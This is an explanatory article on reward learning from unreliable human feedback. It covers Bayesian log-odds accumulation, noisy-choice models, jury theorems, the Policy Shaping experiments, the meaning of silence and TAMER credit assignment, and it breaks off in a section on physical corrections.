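# Learning what people want from many unreliable signals

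## Reading reactions as evidence about what a person wants

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from human behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the goal down as a reward function, a rule that says how good each outcome is, and the system learns by trial and error to score well under it. That rule is hard to write. For example, a household robot rewarded for clear surfaces will also clear a desk where somebody had laid out her papers in order. In reward learning, the system starts without the rule and gathers evidence about it from what people do and say, such as how they carry out a task, which of two results they prefer, and when they reach for the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that people give off much of this evidence without trying. A robot that finds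 shoes in a neat row at the front door can conclude that somebody in the house wants them that way, because somebody must have lined them up.

Suppose a home robot tidies a living room and reshelves the books its owner leaves open. She may like the tidy room, or she may have left each book open to keep her place. She has given the robot no instructions about books, but she sometimes frowns after it does something. A frown just after it reshelves a book is weak evidence that she minds, because she may be frowning at her phone or squinting at the window.

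### Belief and evidence

The robot has two candidate reward functions, one on which she minds and one on which she does not. Its belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the candidates, and the belief it holds before a new signal arrives is the prior. For each candidate there is also a likelihood: the probability of seeing this signal if that candidate were the true one. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, combines them. For a candidate *r* and a signal *s*,

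$$P(r \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(s \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

The robot multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability of the signal if that candidate were correct, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose the prior is 50% that the owner minds and 50% that she doesn't, and that she would frown after 60% of shelvings if she minds and 40% if she doesn't. One frown then raises the belief that she minds from 50% to 60%. If the two likelihoods were 90% and 10%, the same frown would raise it to 90%. Only the ratio between the likelihoods matters. If she frowns after 60% of shelvings whether or not she minds, her frowns give the robot no information about whether she minds, even if its camera sees her face clearly.

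A frown is implicit feedback, a signal that a person gives without meaning to teach the system. People give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down, in order to teach or rate. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms differently. It also counts gestures and spoken comments as implicit, because a system must first interpret them, and it uses a separate label, feedback without intention, for the grimace of someone watching a robot clean badly. Implicit feedback takes little or no effort to give, which is why researchers have tried to learn from faces and from the replies that people type to chatbots. But it requires an extra step, in which a statistical model turns the face or sentence into a value.

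The calculation is easy with two candidates, but real systems face a vast space of possible reward functions, over which the exact calculation is often intractable. Many instead use the single function that fits the data best. That function is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict how good people would find an output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that developers use to tune chatbots, people compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts the network until the responses they preferred tend to get the higher scores. The network can then score responses that nobody has rated. In this simple form, it produces one score per response rather than a belief over possible reward functions, so it doesn't show how uncertain that score is.

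### A person who usually chooses well

The 60% and 40% above were invented. A working system needs a rule that supplies a likelihood for any signal under any candidate reward function, and for that it needs a model of the person. A perfectly rational person would always pick the best option, and a system that assumed as much would treat a single slip as proof. The usual alternative is a person who picks better options more often, but not always:

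$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(r(c)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(r(c')/\beta\big)}$$

Here *C* is the set of options open to the person, *c* is the one she picks, and *r*(*c*) is its reward. The number β measures how noisy her choices are. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this form of the model, in which the person becomes perfectly rational as β approaches zero and her choices become completely random as β grows without limit. Many other papers, including the one by Jeon and colleagues, multiply the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so a large β in those papers means a more rational person.

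If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, a person with β = 0.2 picks it about 99% of the time, a person with β = 1 about 73%, and a person with β = 5 about 55%. Errors also become rarer as the stakes rise. If the better option is ahead by three units, a person with β = 1 picks it about 95% of the time.

The same β controls how much a system learns from each choice. Suppose that shelving an open book is worth one unit less to the owner than leaving it open if she minds, and one unit more if she does not. The robot is initially 50% sure that she minds, then sees her take a book back off the shelf and lay it open again. It becomes 99% sure if it assumes β = 0.2, but only 55% sure if it assumes β = 5.

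*LESS is More* (2020) traces the formula to Luce's axiom, a theory of choice in mathematical psychology. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from a weaker assumption, that a person on average does nearly as well as possible. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this assumption, the formula gives the one that assumes least beyond it. Researchers usually call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational. The model is still the standard one. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for all the feedback it considers.

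### Demonstrations, corrections and ratings as choices

Jeon and colleagues propose treating pushing a robot's arm away as a choice, like picking one of two responses on a screen, even though it doesn't look like one. They call both reward-rational choice. To interpret a piece of behaviour, a designer specifies the options the person was choosing among and a "grounding" that translates each option into something the robot could do. The noisy-choice formula then gives the likelihood.

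If the owner tidies the room herself while the robot watches, she is giving a demonstration, and her options are all the ways she could have tidied. If she pushes the robot's arm aside as it reaches for a book, she is giving a correction. Her options are all the pushes she could have given, and each push represents the robot's original path, bent smoothly to pass through the point where that push would move the arm. If she switches the robot off, her options are to let it finish or to have it stop where it is.

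Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how its behavior compared with their expectations. On that reading, a thumbs-up means the person prefers what the robot did to what they had expected, and a thumbs-down means the reverse. If someone frowns when the robot shelves an open book, the robot could read the frown the same way, as a preference for leaving the book open. But people don't choose to frown quite as they choose to press a button, and Jeon and colleagues grant that their scheme will not fit every kind of feedback.

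The weak point of this approach is that the system often has to guess which options the person had. In a comparison, both options are on the screen, but in a demonstration or a correction, the system sees only what the person did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy wrapper made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will conclude that she likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

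They then simulated such mistakes on grid maps, where a robot had to infer from a demonstrated route how much a person disliked crossing lava. Many of the mistakes did little harm. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch they tried, and the effects of some kinds cancelled out on average. The worst losses came when the person and the robot each had options in mind that the other lacked, and the best option was one that only the robot had considered. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The best of those routes was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava but didn't reach the goal, so its estimate of what she wanted was badly wrong.

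### Objections to the noisy-choice model

Some objections concern the formula itself. *LESS is More* discusses its problem with duplicate options. If leaving a book open and shelving it are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of one half. But if "shelve it with the left arm" and "shelve it with the right arm" count as separate options, the probability of leaving it open drops to one third, although nothing about the owner has changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that the formula describes limited human reasoning poorly, because a person who followed it exactly would have to know the value of every action perfectly and would err only when choosing among them.

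A more serious objection is that people's errors are not random. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that feedback depends on who gives it and in what setting, and that it changes as the person tires or learns, while the usual models assume unbiased noise. They concede that these models remain in use because simple assumptions keep the learning problem tractable.

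*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested the effect of this simplification by simulating people with known biases, such as short-sightedness or undue optimism, and measuring how much probability a learner ended up giving to their true reward function. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that knew the bias could learn more from some biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In the paper's driving example, a far-sighted driver does the same thing whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals this by starting to overtake. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming noise. However, the subjects were simulated, and a learner would not be told a real owner's bias.

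Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model of the person has to be. They proved that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead the system to infer a reward function far from the true one. The proof, though, needs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the system observed. Under a smoothness condition, which roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes the person turn away from it, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. That condition can fail even in simple navigation problems, but in their experiments, which included demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward. The noisy-choice model can therefore be useful without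 being exactly right, but it has to be close, and leaving out a strong bias can make it very inaccurate.

### How a single inference goes wrong

Metz and colleagues describe processing feedback as a translation in which the system takes a raw measurement, such as a video of a face, and assigns it a value and a target (the behaviour the value is about). Either assignment can be wrong, and so can the person's own judgement.

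In a misreading, the robot gets the signal itself wrong, as when the owner squints at the low sun and the robot records a frown. In a misattribution, the robot reads the frown correctly but links it to the wrong event, such as how it handled the book, when she was frowning at a message on her phone or at the noise of the motor. Deliberate feedback can be misattributed too, because a single correction changes many features of a motion at once, as *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) notes. If an owner pushes the arm away from her book and the push also moves it away from a lamp, the robot can't tell from the push alone which she had in mind.

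In a mistaken evaluation, the system makes neither error, but the person is wrong about what happened or how good it was. For example, she frowns because she thinks the robot has lost her page, when it has put in a bookmark. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how such errors get into training data with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second description, which cannot be more probable, since everybody who fits it also fits the first. A reward model trained on judgements like these learns to score the wrong answer above the correct one.

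Each of these mistakes can be random or systematic. When a system collects many signals, this distinction matters more than which mistake occurred. A random error is independent of the other errors and of the question being decided. Messages that annoy the owner arrive at all hours, both after the robot has shelved a book and after it has left one alone, so the frowns they cause don't favour either answer and tend to cancel out. A systematic error pushes in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur. If the robot always shelves books at dusk, when the sun is in her eyes, she frowns every evening and the robot gathers more false evidence that she minds. Horter and colleagues observe that a fixed β treats all departures from a person's true preferences as uniform random noise. It therefore makes no allowance for systematic errors.

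Repeated measurements reveal only random error. Metz and colleagues suggest asking for feedback on the same behaviour several times to estimate how much the answers vary, but they note that bias is difficult to measure without an independent reference. Such a reference rarely exists for a person's wishes. An owner who squints every evening gives consistent data, but the robot may misread the squint the same way each time. The robot therefore cannot treat agreement among its signals as proof that they are accurate, even though it has little else to go on. When can a system that is often wrong about single signals still be right about the person?

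## How unreliable signals add up to a reliable belief

A system can correctly become nearly certain about what a person wants even when almost half of the signals it receives are wrong. For this to work, each signal must be right a little more often than wrong, and the errors must be independent of one another. If both conditions hold, the evidence accumulates faster than the errors, and a short formula gives the number of signals the system needs.

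### The log-odds rule

Suppose that whenever the robot shelves an open book, the owner either frowns or smiles. Let *C*, the consistency of her reactions, be the probability that a reaction correctly shows whether she minds. She frowns with probability *C* if she minds and 1 − *C* if she doesn't, so a frown is *C*/(1 − *C*) times as likely if she minds as if she doesn't.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds, meaning the probability that she minds divided by the probability that she doesn't. Each frown multiplies the odds by *C*/(1 − *C*), and each smile divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

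$$\ln(\text{new odds}) = \ln(\text{old odds}) \pm \ln\frac{C}{1-C}$$

The size of the step measures how much evidence one signal provides. It is 2.2 at *C* = 0.9, 0.85 at *C* = 0.7 and 0.2 at *C* = 0.55. At *C* = 0.5 it is zero, because the owner's signal is no more informative than a coin toss. In the noisy-choice model, the step equals the difference in reward between the two options divided by β.

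Since a smile exactly cancels a frown, the robot only has to track the lead, Δ, which is the number of frowns minus the number of smiles. If it starts from even odds, the probability that she minds is

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

At *C* = 0.7, a lead of one gives 70%, a lead of two gives 84% and a lead of four gives 97%. These figures assume a prior of 50%. If the robot had begun with only a 10% belief that she minds, a lead of four would raise it to 77%.

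The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher and mathematician, had already found this result for juries. *On the significance of the absolute margin* (List, 2004) shows that, as a consequence, the probability that the majority is right depends on its lead and on the jurors' competence, but not on how many jurors voted or what proportion of them agreed. At a given *C*, four frowns and no smiles are exactly as strong evidence that she minds as 52 frowns and 48 smiles. A split of 52 to 48 would be very unlikely at *C* = 0.7 whether or not she minds, but Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the two likelihoods. In practice, a robot that saw such a split should suspect that *C* is much lower than 0.7.

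List also shows that the result can fail when jurors are not equally reliable in both directions, and everyday reactions often aren't. Suppose the owner frowns after half of all shelvings if she minds and after a tenth if she doesn't, and otherwise keeps a blank face. A frown then multiplies the odds that she minds by 5, while a blank face multiplies them by 5/9. It takes between two and three blank faces to cancel one frown, so the robot has to count frowns and blank faces separately.

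### How many signals it takes

Each signal points to the truth with probability *C* and away from it with probability 1 − *C*, so the lead grows on average by 2*C* − 1 per signal. At *C* = 0.7 it grows by 0.4 per signal, so a lead of four takes about 10 signals. At *C* = 0.55 it grows by only 0.1 per signal, and the robot also needs a larger lead. To be about 95% sure, it needs a lead of 15, which takes about 150 signals. If only one action in ten draws any reaction, the robot has to act about 1,500 times.

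| Consistency *C* | Lead needed for 95% | Signals, on average | Actions, if one in ten draws a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.55 | 15 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 0.51 | 74 | 3,700 | 37,000 |

Low consistency therefore costs twice over, because each signal is worth less and more of the signals cancel. When *C* is close to one half, ln(*C*/(1 − *C*)) is approximately 2(2*C* − 1). If *T* is the log-odds the system wants to reach (about 2.9 for 95%) and *L* is the feedback rate, the probability that an action draws a signal at all, the number of actions is roughly

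$$N \approx \frac{T}{2L\,(2C-1)^2}$$

Halving the feedback rate doubles the number of actions needed to settle a question, but halving 2*C* − 1 quadruples it. A source that responds to every action with *C* = 0.55 needs about 150 actions, while one that responds to only one action in ten, but with *C* = 0.8, needs about 50. Raising a poor face reader's consistency from 0.55 to 0.6 saves a designer as much time as collecting nearly four times as many frowns.

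These counts are averages, and individual runs vary a good deal. After exactly 150 signals at *C* = 0.55, the average lead is 15, but its standard deviation is about 12, and in roughly one run in ten most of the signals point the wrong way. A robot that instead waits until one side is ahead by 15 will be right about 95% of the time.

### Majority votes and the jury theorem

A simpler method is to collect a fixed number of signals and go with the majority. Condorcet analysed this method in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents his theorem. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with each larger odd number of voters and approaches one.

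For *n* signals, where *n* is odd, the probability that most of them are correct is

$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, C^{h}(1-C)^{n-h}$$

At *C* = 0.55, a single signal is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 signals about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. If each voter is more accurate, the group can be much smaller. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) note in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that a majority of 13 voters who are each right 80% of the time is right more than 99% of the time. By their formula for trading numbers against competence, it takes about 19 voters at 55% to replace each voter at 70%, which is close to what the inverse-square rule predicts.

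The theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, and its accuracy falls towards zero as it grows. A robot that misreads 55% of its owner's frowns and smiles, and doesn't know it, will become more confident in the wrong answer as it collects more data. If it knew its error rate, it could reverse every signal and learn as fast as it would from a source that is right 55% of the time.

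Voters can fail to be independent even if they never speak to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann point to common causes, such as misleading evidence that all the voters saw, or a hot, noisy room that impaired everyone's judgement. The low evening sun is such a cause for the robot, so a hundred squints at dusk give it little more evidence than one. They think this kind of problem makes the theorem's conclusion that crowds are nearly infallible untenable, but they still defend the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better.

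### Policy Shaping: the rule in a learning system

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) used the log-odds rule in Advise, an algorithm for a learner that plays a game for points while a teacher says "right" or "wrong" after some of its moves. Advise treats each label as evidence about whether that move was the best one in that situation, whereas earlier methods converted the labels into extra points. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the best move, that noise flips some labels on the way to the learner, and that each label refers to the move the learner has just made.

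For every move in every situation, Advise keeps the lead of "right" over "wrong" labels. It also assumes that each situation has only one best move, so a "right" for one move counts against the others. The weight of a move *a* is

$$C^{\Delta_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j}$$

Suppose there are four possible moves and *C* = 0.7. If one move has a lead of two and the others have no labels, its probability of being the best rises from 25% to about 64%. Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the learner's own estimates, which are based on the game's points. Griffith and colleagues obtained those estimates with Bayesian Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how many points each move will eventually bring and how uncertain that estimate is. If the learner's own experience gave the labelled move only a 10% chance of being the best and each of the others 30%, the labelled move's combined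 probability would be about 38%.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. Pac-Man had a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. The researchers simulated the teacher by labelling the best move in each situation by hand and having a program pass on those labels at chosen values of *L* and *C*.

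They compared Advise with three methods that turn a label into a positive or negative reward. Reward Shaping adds the reward to the game's points. Action Biasing adds it to a move's estimated value when the learner chooses, and leaves the points unchanged. With Control Sharing, the learner plays the move with the best feedback total some of the time. The table shows each method's score over 300 games, on a scale where 0 is the same learner without feedback and 1 is the highest possible score. The first number in each cell is for Pac-Man and the second is for Frogger.

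| Setting | Advise | Action Biasing | Reward Shaping | Control Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: *L* = 1, *C* = 1 | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| Reduced frequency: *L* = 0.1, *C* = 1 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Moderate: *L* = 0.5, *C* = 0.8 | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.05 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reduced consistency: *L* = 1, *C* = 0.55 | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0 | −2.87 / −0.32 |

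(In the original table, the values of *L* and *C* for reduced frequency and reduced consistency appear to be swapped. The column headings agree with the paper's text and learning curves, so the scores here follow the headings.)

The results clearly show the theory's two middle cases. Every method gained at least a little when the teacher labelled only one move in ten but was always right, and none gained much when the teacher labelled every move but was right only 55% of the time. In the second case, Advise did about as well as the learner without feedback in both games. The other three methods did worse than that learner in Pac-Man, and Control Sharing also did worse in Frogger.

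The other three methods did badly because they responded just as strongly to unreliable labels as to reliable ones. In Pac-Man, Action Biasing and Reward Shaping counted a label as 100 points, ten times the value of a food pellet, whether the teacher was right 100% or 55% of the time. These two methods and Control Sharing also set the influence of feedback with a number that went up by 1 with each label and down by only 0.001 at each step without one. In Control Sharing, a single label was enough for the feedback alone to determine the choice. A teacher who labeled every move therefore had the most influence even at *C* = 0.55, when the labels were least informative. In Advise, one such label moves a belief from 50% to 55%, and the next is almost as likely to move it back as to move it further.

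The comparison somewhat favoured Advise, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the correct *C* in each setting but tuned the other methods only once, for perfect feedback. In a later Pac-Man test of Action Biasing, a reward of 1,000 points per label helped at moderate feedback quality but did severe damage at *C* = 0.55, where the best value was zero. So the older methods could also have avoided harm if retuned for each teacher. Advise has the advantage of needing only one setting, which doesn't depend on the game. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to 33,360 situations without changing any settings, Advise still learned faster than the learner without feedback, while feedback made almost no difference to the other methods.

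Advise needs an estimate of *C*, which a real teacher won't supply. When the true value was 0.8 and half the moves had labels, assuming 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these two games. But Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating *C* can lead to bad choices in general, particularly when feedback is rare.

### The reviewers' doubts

In the anonymous reviews published by NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer wanted to see feedback rates below 1%, which the published experiments don't include. The formula suggests that if one action in 200 draws a label, settling a question would take about 1,000 actions with a teacher whose *C* is 0.8, and about 30,000 with a teacher whose *C* is 0.55. Advise also has to collect labels separately for each situation, because it doesn't carry a label over from one situation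 to a similar one. A home robot could learn faster by treating all open books as one question, but only if the owner feels the same about all of them.

The same reviewer worried about teachers who change their standard on purpose. To train a rat to pull a chain, a psychologist first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. A "right" from the first stage correctly signals the trainer's immediate aim but is misleading about the final goal. A rule that adds up every label will keep counting the early praise, because the trainer's later silence doesn't lower the total.

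The authors replied that the labels only steer the learner's exploration, and that the game's own points should produce the right behaviour once the teacher's shaping ends. That works for Pac-Man, which keeps score, but not for a robot trying to learn what its owner wants, because it has only the owner's reactions to learn from. Such a robot would have to give old signals less weight or model how the teacher's feedback changes during the lesson.

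### Human teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They all judged the same moves, so differences in the results could not come from some having seen better play. The researchers then trained a learner on each set of labels, with *C* fixed at 0.7. They averaged its score over 1,000 games, including the early ones, because the learner would eventually master these boards without help.

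Without a teacher, the learner averaged 426 points on one board and 354 on the other. A simulated teacher raised these averages to 444 and 372, and the volunteers raised them to 462 and 413. The volunteers probably did better because they could approve of several winning strategies, while the simulated teacher used only one and marked every departure from it as bad, even moves that belonged to other winning strategies. The result suggests that the rule works with real people, but it doesn't show that people teach better than a simulated teacher that accounts for those other strategies.

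It also doesn't show that people's errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. If a volunteer wrongly believes that a corner is safe, ten labels for moving into it may all come from that one mistake, but the log-odds rule would count each label as separate evidence.

### What silence means

The volunteers stayed silent after about 30% of the moves. Advise ignores silence, which is right if a teacher is equally likely to respond to good and bad actions. Otherwise silence is a signal too. If the person responds to good actions at a rate *L*₊ and to bad ones at a rate *L*₋, each silence multiplies the odds that the action was good by

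$$\frac{1-L_{+}}{1-L_{-}}$$

Suppose the owner comments on one good action in ten and on half of the bad ones. One silence multiplies the odds that she approves by 1.8, which raises the robot's belief that she approves from 50% to about 64%. Five silences raise it to 95%. If she instead praised half of the good actions and commented on only a tenth of the bad ones, the same five silences would make the robot 95% sure that she disapproved.

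*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) examined which of these patterns people follow. In the main task, volunteers trained an animated dog to chase rats out of a field by rewarding it, punishing it or doing nothing. The researchers called a trainer reward-focused if she responded to most correct actions but fewer than half of the incorrect ones, and punishment-focused if she did the reverse. Of 227 training sessions, 125 were reward-focused and 6 were punishment-focused. In another 93, the trainer responded to most actions of both kinds, and in the remaining 3 she rarely responded at all.

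For most of the reward-focused trainers, then, silence suggested a mistake. But Loftin and colleagues had recruited partly from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is common advice. When they hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, trainers responded to both good and bad actions in 151 of 178 sessions with the same dog. A designer therefore can't safely assume in advance what silence means. Getting it backwards is worse than ignoring silence, because the learner then treats silence meant as disapproval as approval.

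*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, an earlier paper by the same group (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), describes an algorithm that infers what a trainer's silence means. It starts from situations in which explicit rewards and punishments have already shown the correct action, and checks whether the trainer was silent more often after correct actions or incorrect ones. It then applies that pattern to situations that are still unclear. In a study with mostly experienced dog trainers, the algorithm learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a similar version that ignored silence. With simulated trainers, the advantage grew as the trainer's responses became more lopsided, and the algorithm lost little when they were balanced.

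Even the version that ignored silence did much better than methods that average rewards. In the first of the two volunteer studies, it learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for two algorithms that scored each reward as +1 and each punishment as −1 and averaged the scores. An average doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, because ten rewards in a row give the same average as one. But the task was easy to judge. The trainers' explicit responses were wrong only about 8.5% of the time in the volunteer studies and 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study, so *C* was far above the 0.55 at which Advise stopped gaining.

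Telling people how the system will interpret their silence doesn't necessarily help. Cederborg and colleagues told half of their volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. The first instruction made the labels less useful, lowering scores to 447 and 371, and the second left scores almost unchanged. The learner did best when it read silence as approval, whichever instruction the volunteers had heard. People may naturally use silence that way. But the moves in the videos were also better than random play, so assuming every move was good would have helped the learner regardless of what silence meant. The researchers confirmed that a data set marking every move as good worked better than one marking every move as bad.

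The meaning of silence can also change during training. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stopped giving rewards once the learner seemed to have mastered the task. A learner that had correctly learned that a trainer's silence meant disapproval would then mistake her satisfaction for criticism and might abandon what it had just learned. In Loftin and colleagues' first volunteer study, trainers kept to one pattern of feedback in about 85% of sessions. In about 7%, they switched from mainly rewarding correct actions to responding to both correct and incorrect ones, perhaps because the dog was now mostly right and they wanted to single out its remaining mistakes.

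Silence can mislead a system that ignores the reason for it. If the owner is out, her silence through five shelvings is no evidence of approval, but a robot that applied the earlier figures would become 95% sure that she approved. The same problem arises when unhappy users leave without giving a rating. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot and 600 of them dislike it. Half of the satisfied users rate it, but only a tenth of the unhappy ones do, so the developer receives 200 positive ratings and 60 negative ones. Under the log-odds rule, that lead of 140 would make the developer nearly certain that people like the chatbot, even at *C* = 0.55, and more users would only widen the lead. Counting every departure as a complaint wouldn't fix this, since satisfied people also leave once they have what they came for. The developer would need to know how often each group leaves without rating.

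Studies of feedback can lose people in the same way. Of the 126 people in Loftin and colleagues' first volunteer study, 71 finished training at least one dog, and the analysis covers only sessions that the trainer marked as complete. If people were more likely to quit training a dog that wasn't learning, the 17% and 19% success rates of the two averaging algorithms are too high.

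## Working out what a reaction was about

Adding up frowns only helps if the robot knows what each one was about. In the Advise experiments, every label from the simulated teacher referred to the move the learner had just made. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) state a similar assumption in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, that human feedback is immediate and accurate whenever it comes. They study a robot that learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. If a person interrupts and substitutes another action, the robot treats every action except the substitute as unacceptable in that situation.

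In a living room, it is harder to tell what a reaction was about. The owner needs a moment to notice that her book is gone, and by the time she frowns the robot may be dusting a lamp. She may also frown early, when she sees the arm reaching for the book. The arm moves, the motor whines and the book closes at the same time, so even a well-timed frown has several possible causes. Or she may be frowning at something unrelated to the robot, such as a message on her phone.

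*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied reactions that come before an attempt has succeeded or failed. Sixty people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm whenever they saw fit. The robot was set to fail on a quarter of its attempts for half of the participants, and on three quarters for the other half. People watching the better robot corrected 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for people watching the worse robot. Those watching the better robot left 2.8% of the attempts that would have failed uncorrected, compared with 11.3% for the worse robot.

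The researchers had predicted the reverse, expecting people to trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They now suspect that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. If so, whether a person pushes the robot depends on what they expect to happen next, and therefore on how the robot has performed so far. Wang and colleagues advise learning mainly from the correction and relying less on the motion before it, particularly when the robot is incompetent. They also consider missed corrections more harmful than unnecessary ones, because an unnecessary push still guides the shape to the right hole, while a robot that nobody corrects before it fails can learn that failing was fine.

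### Spreading credit over recent actions

TAMER, a framework developed by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, deals with reactions that come late. A person watches a learner and rewards or punishes it. The learner trains a model to predict the reward she would give for each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Because she needs time to judge an action and respond, TAMER divides the credit for each reward among several recent actions, using a probability distribution of human delays. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this idea to research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks.

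If an action began at time *t*₀ and ended at *t*₁, and the reaction came at time *h*, the action's credit is the probability that the delay was between *h* − *t*₁ and *h* − *t*₀:

$$c = \int_{h-t_1}^{h-t_0} f(x)\,dx$$

Here *f* is the density of the delay. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) uses the gamma distribution that Knox and Stone suggested, with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. If the second number is a scale in seconds, the most likely delay is 0.28 seconds and the average is 0.56 seconds. A learner that acts every half second would give its latest action 53% of the credit, the one before it 34%, the one before that 10%, and all earlier actions the remaining 3%. For a slow robot, the delay matters only around a change of activity. If the owner frowns 0.3 seconds after the robot has turned from the book to the lamp, the book gets 71% of the credit and the lamp 29%.

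Researchers apply these credits in different ways. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* multiplies the reward by the credit before training on it. According to *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019), TAMER and its neural-network successor, Deep TAMER, instead use the credit to weight the squared error between the reward and the model's prediction. Suppose a frown counts as −1 and an earlier action gets 10% of the credit. Scaling the reward trains the model to predict −0.1 for that action, as if the owner disliked it slightly. Weighting the error trains the model towards −1 but gives that example a tenth of the usual weight, so clearer feedback about the same action can easily outweigh it. Weighting the error therefore treats the credit as a degree of doubt about what the frown meant, which is closer to what the formula calculates.

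Nobody has settled which delay distribution works best. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls the question largely unexplored and says researchers often use a uniform distribution bounded by the average human reaction time.

Even with a better distribution, the action closest in time to a reaction may not have caused it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this shortcut as common in reinforcement learning, where an action near an outcome gets high credit whether or not it produced the outcome. Timing can't show whether the owner reacted to the closing of the book or the noise of the motor. A distribution of delays also gives credit only to actions that came before the reaction, so it credits an early frown to whatever the robot did before reaching for the book. (EMPATHIC, a system for learning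 from facial expressions that a later section describes, uses a window of time instead.) Finally, the credits add up to 100%, so TAMER divides the blame among the robot's actions even if the owner is frowning at her phone.

Some of these errors cancel out if the robot tidies in a different order every day, because the book is blamed every time while the misplaced blame goes to the lamp one day and the cushions the next. But if the robot always dusts the lamp straight after shelving the book, the lamp is blamed every day too.

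### Corrections that change more than the person intended

When a robot's owner pushes its arm, the push shows when she objected and roughly where she wanted the arm to go. But a push usually changes more than one thing. For example, someone who pulls the arm to bring a coffee cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height and its angle. The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and compares the features of the two paths:

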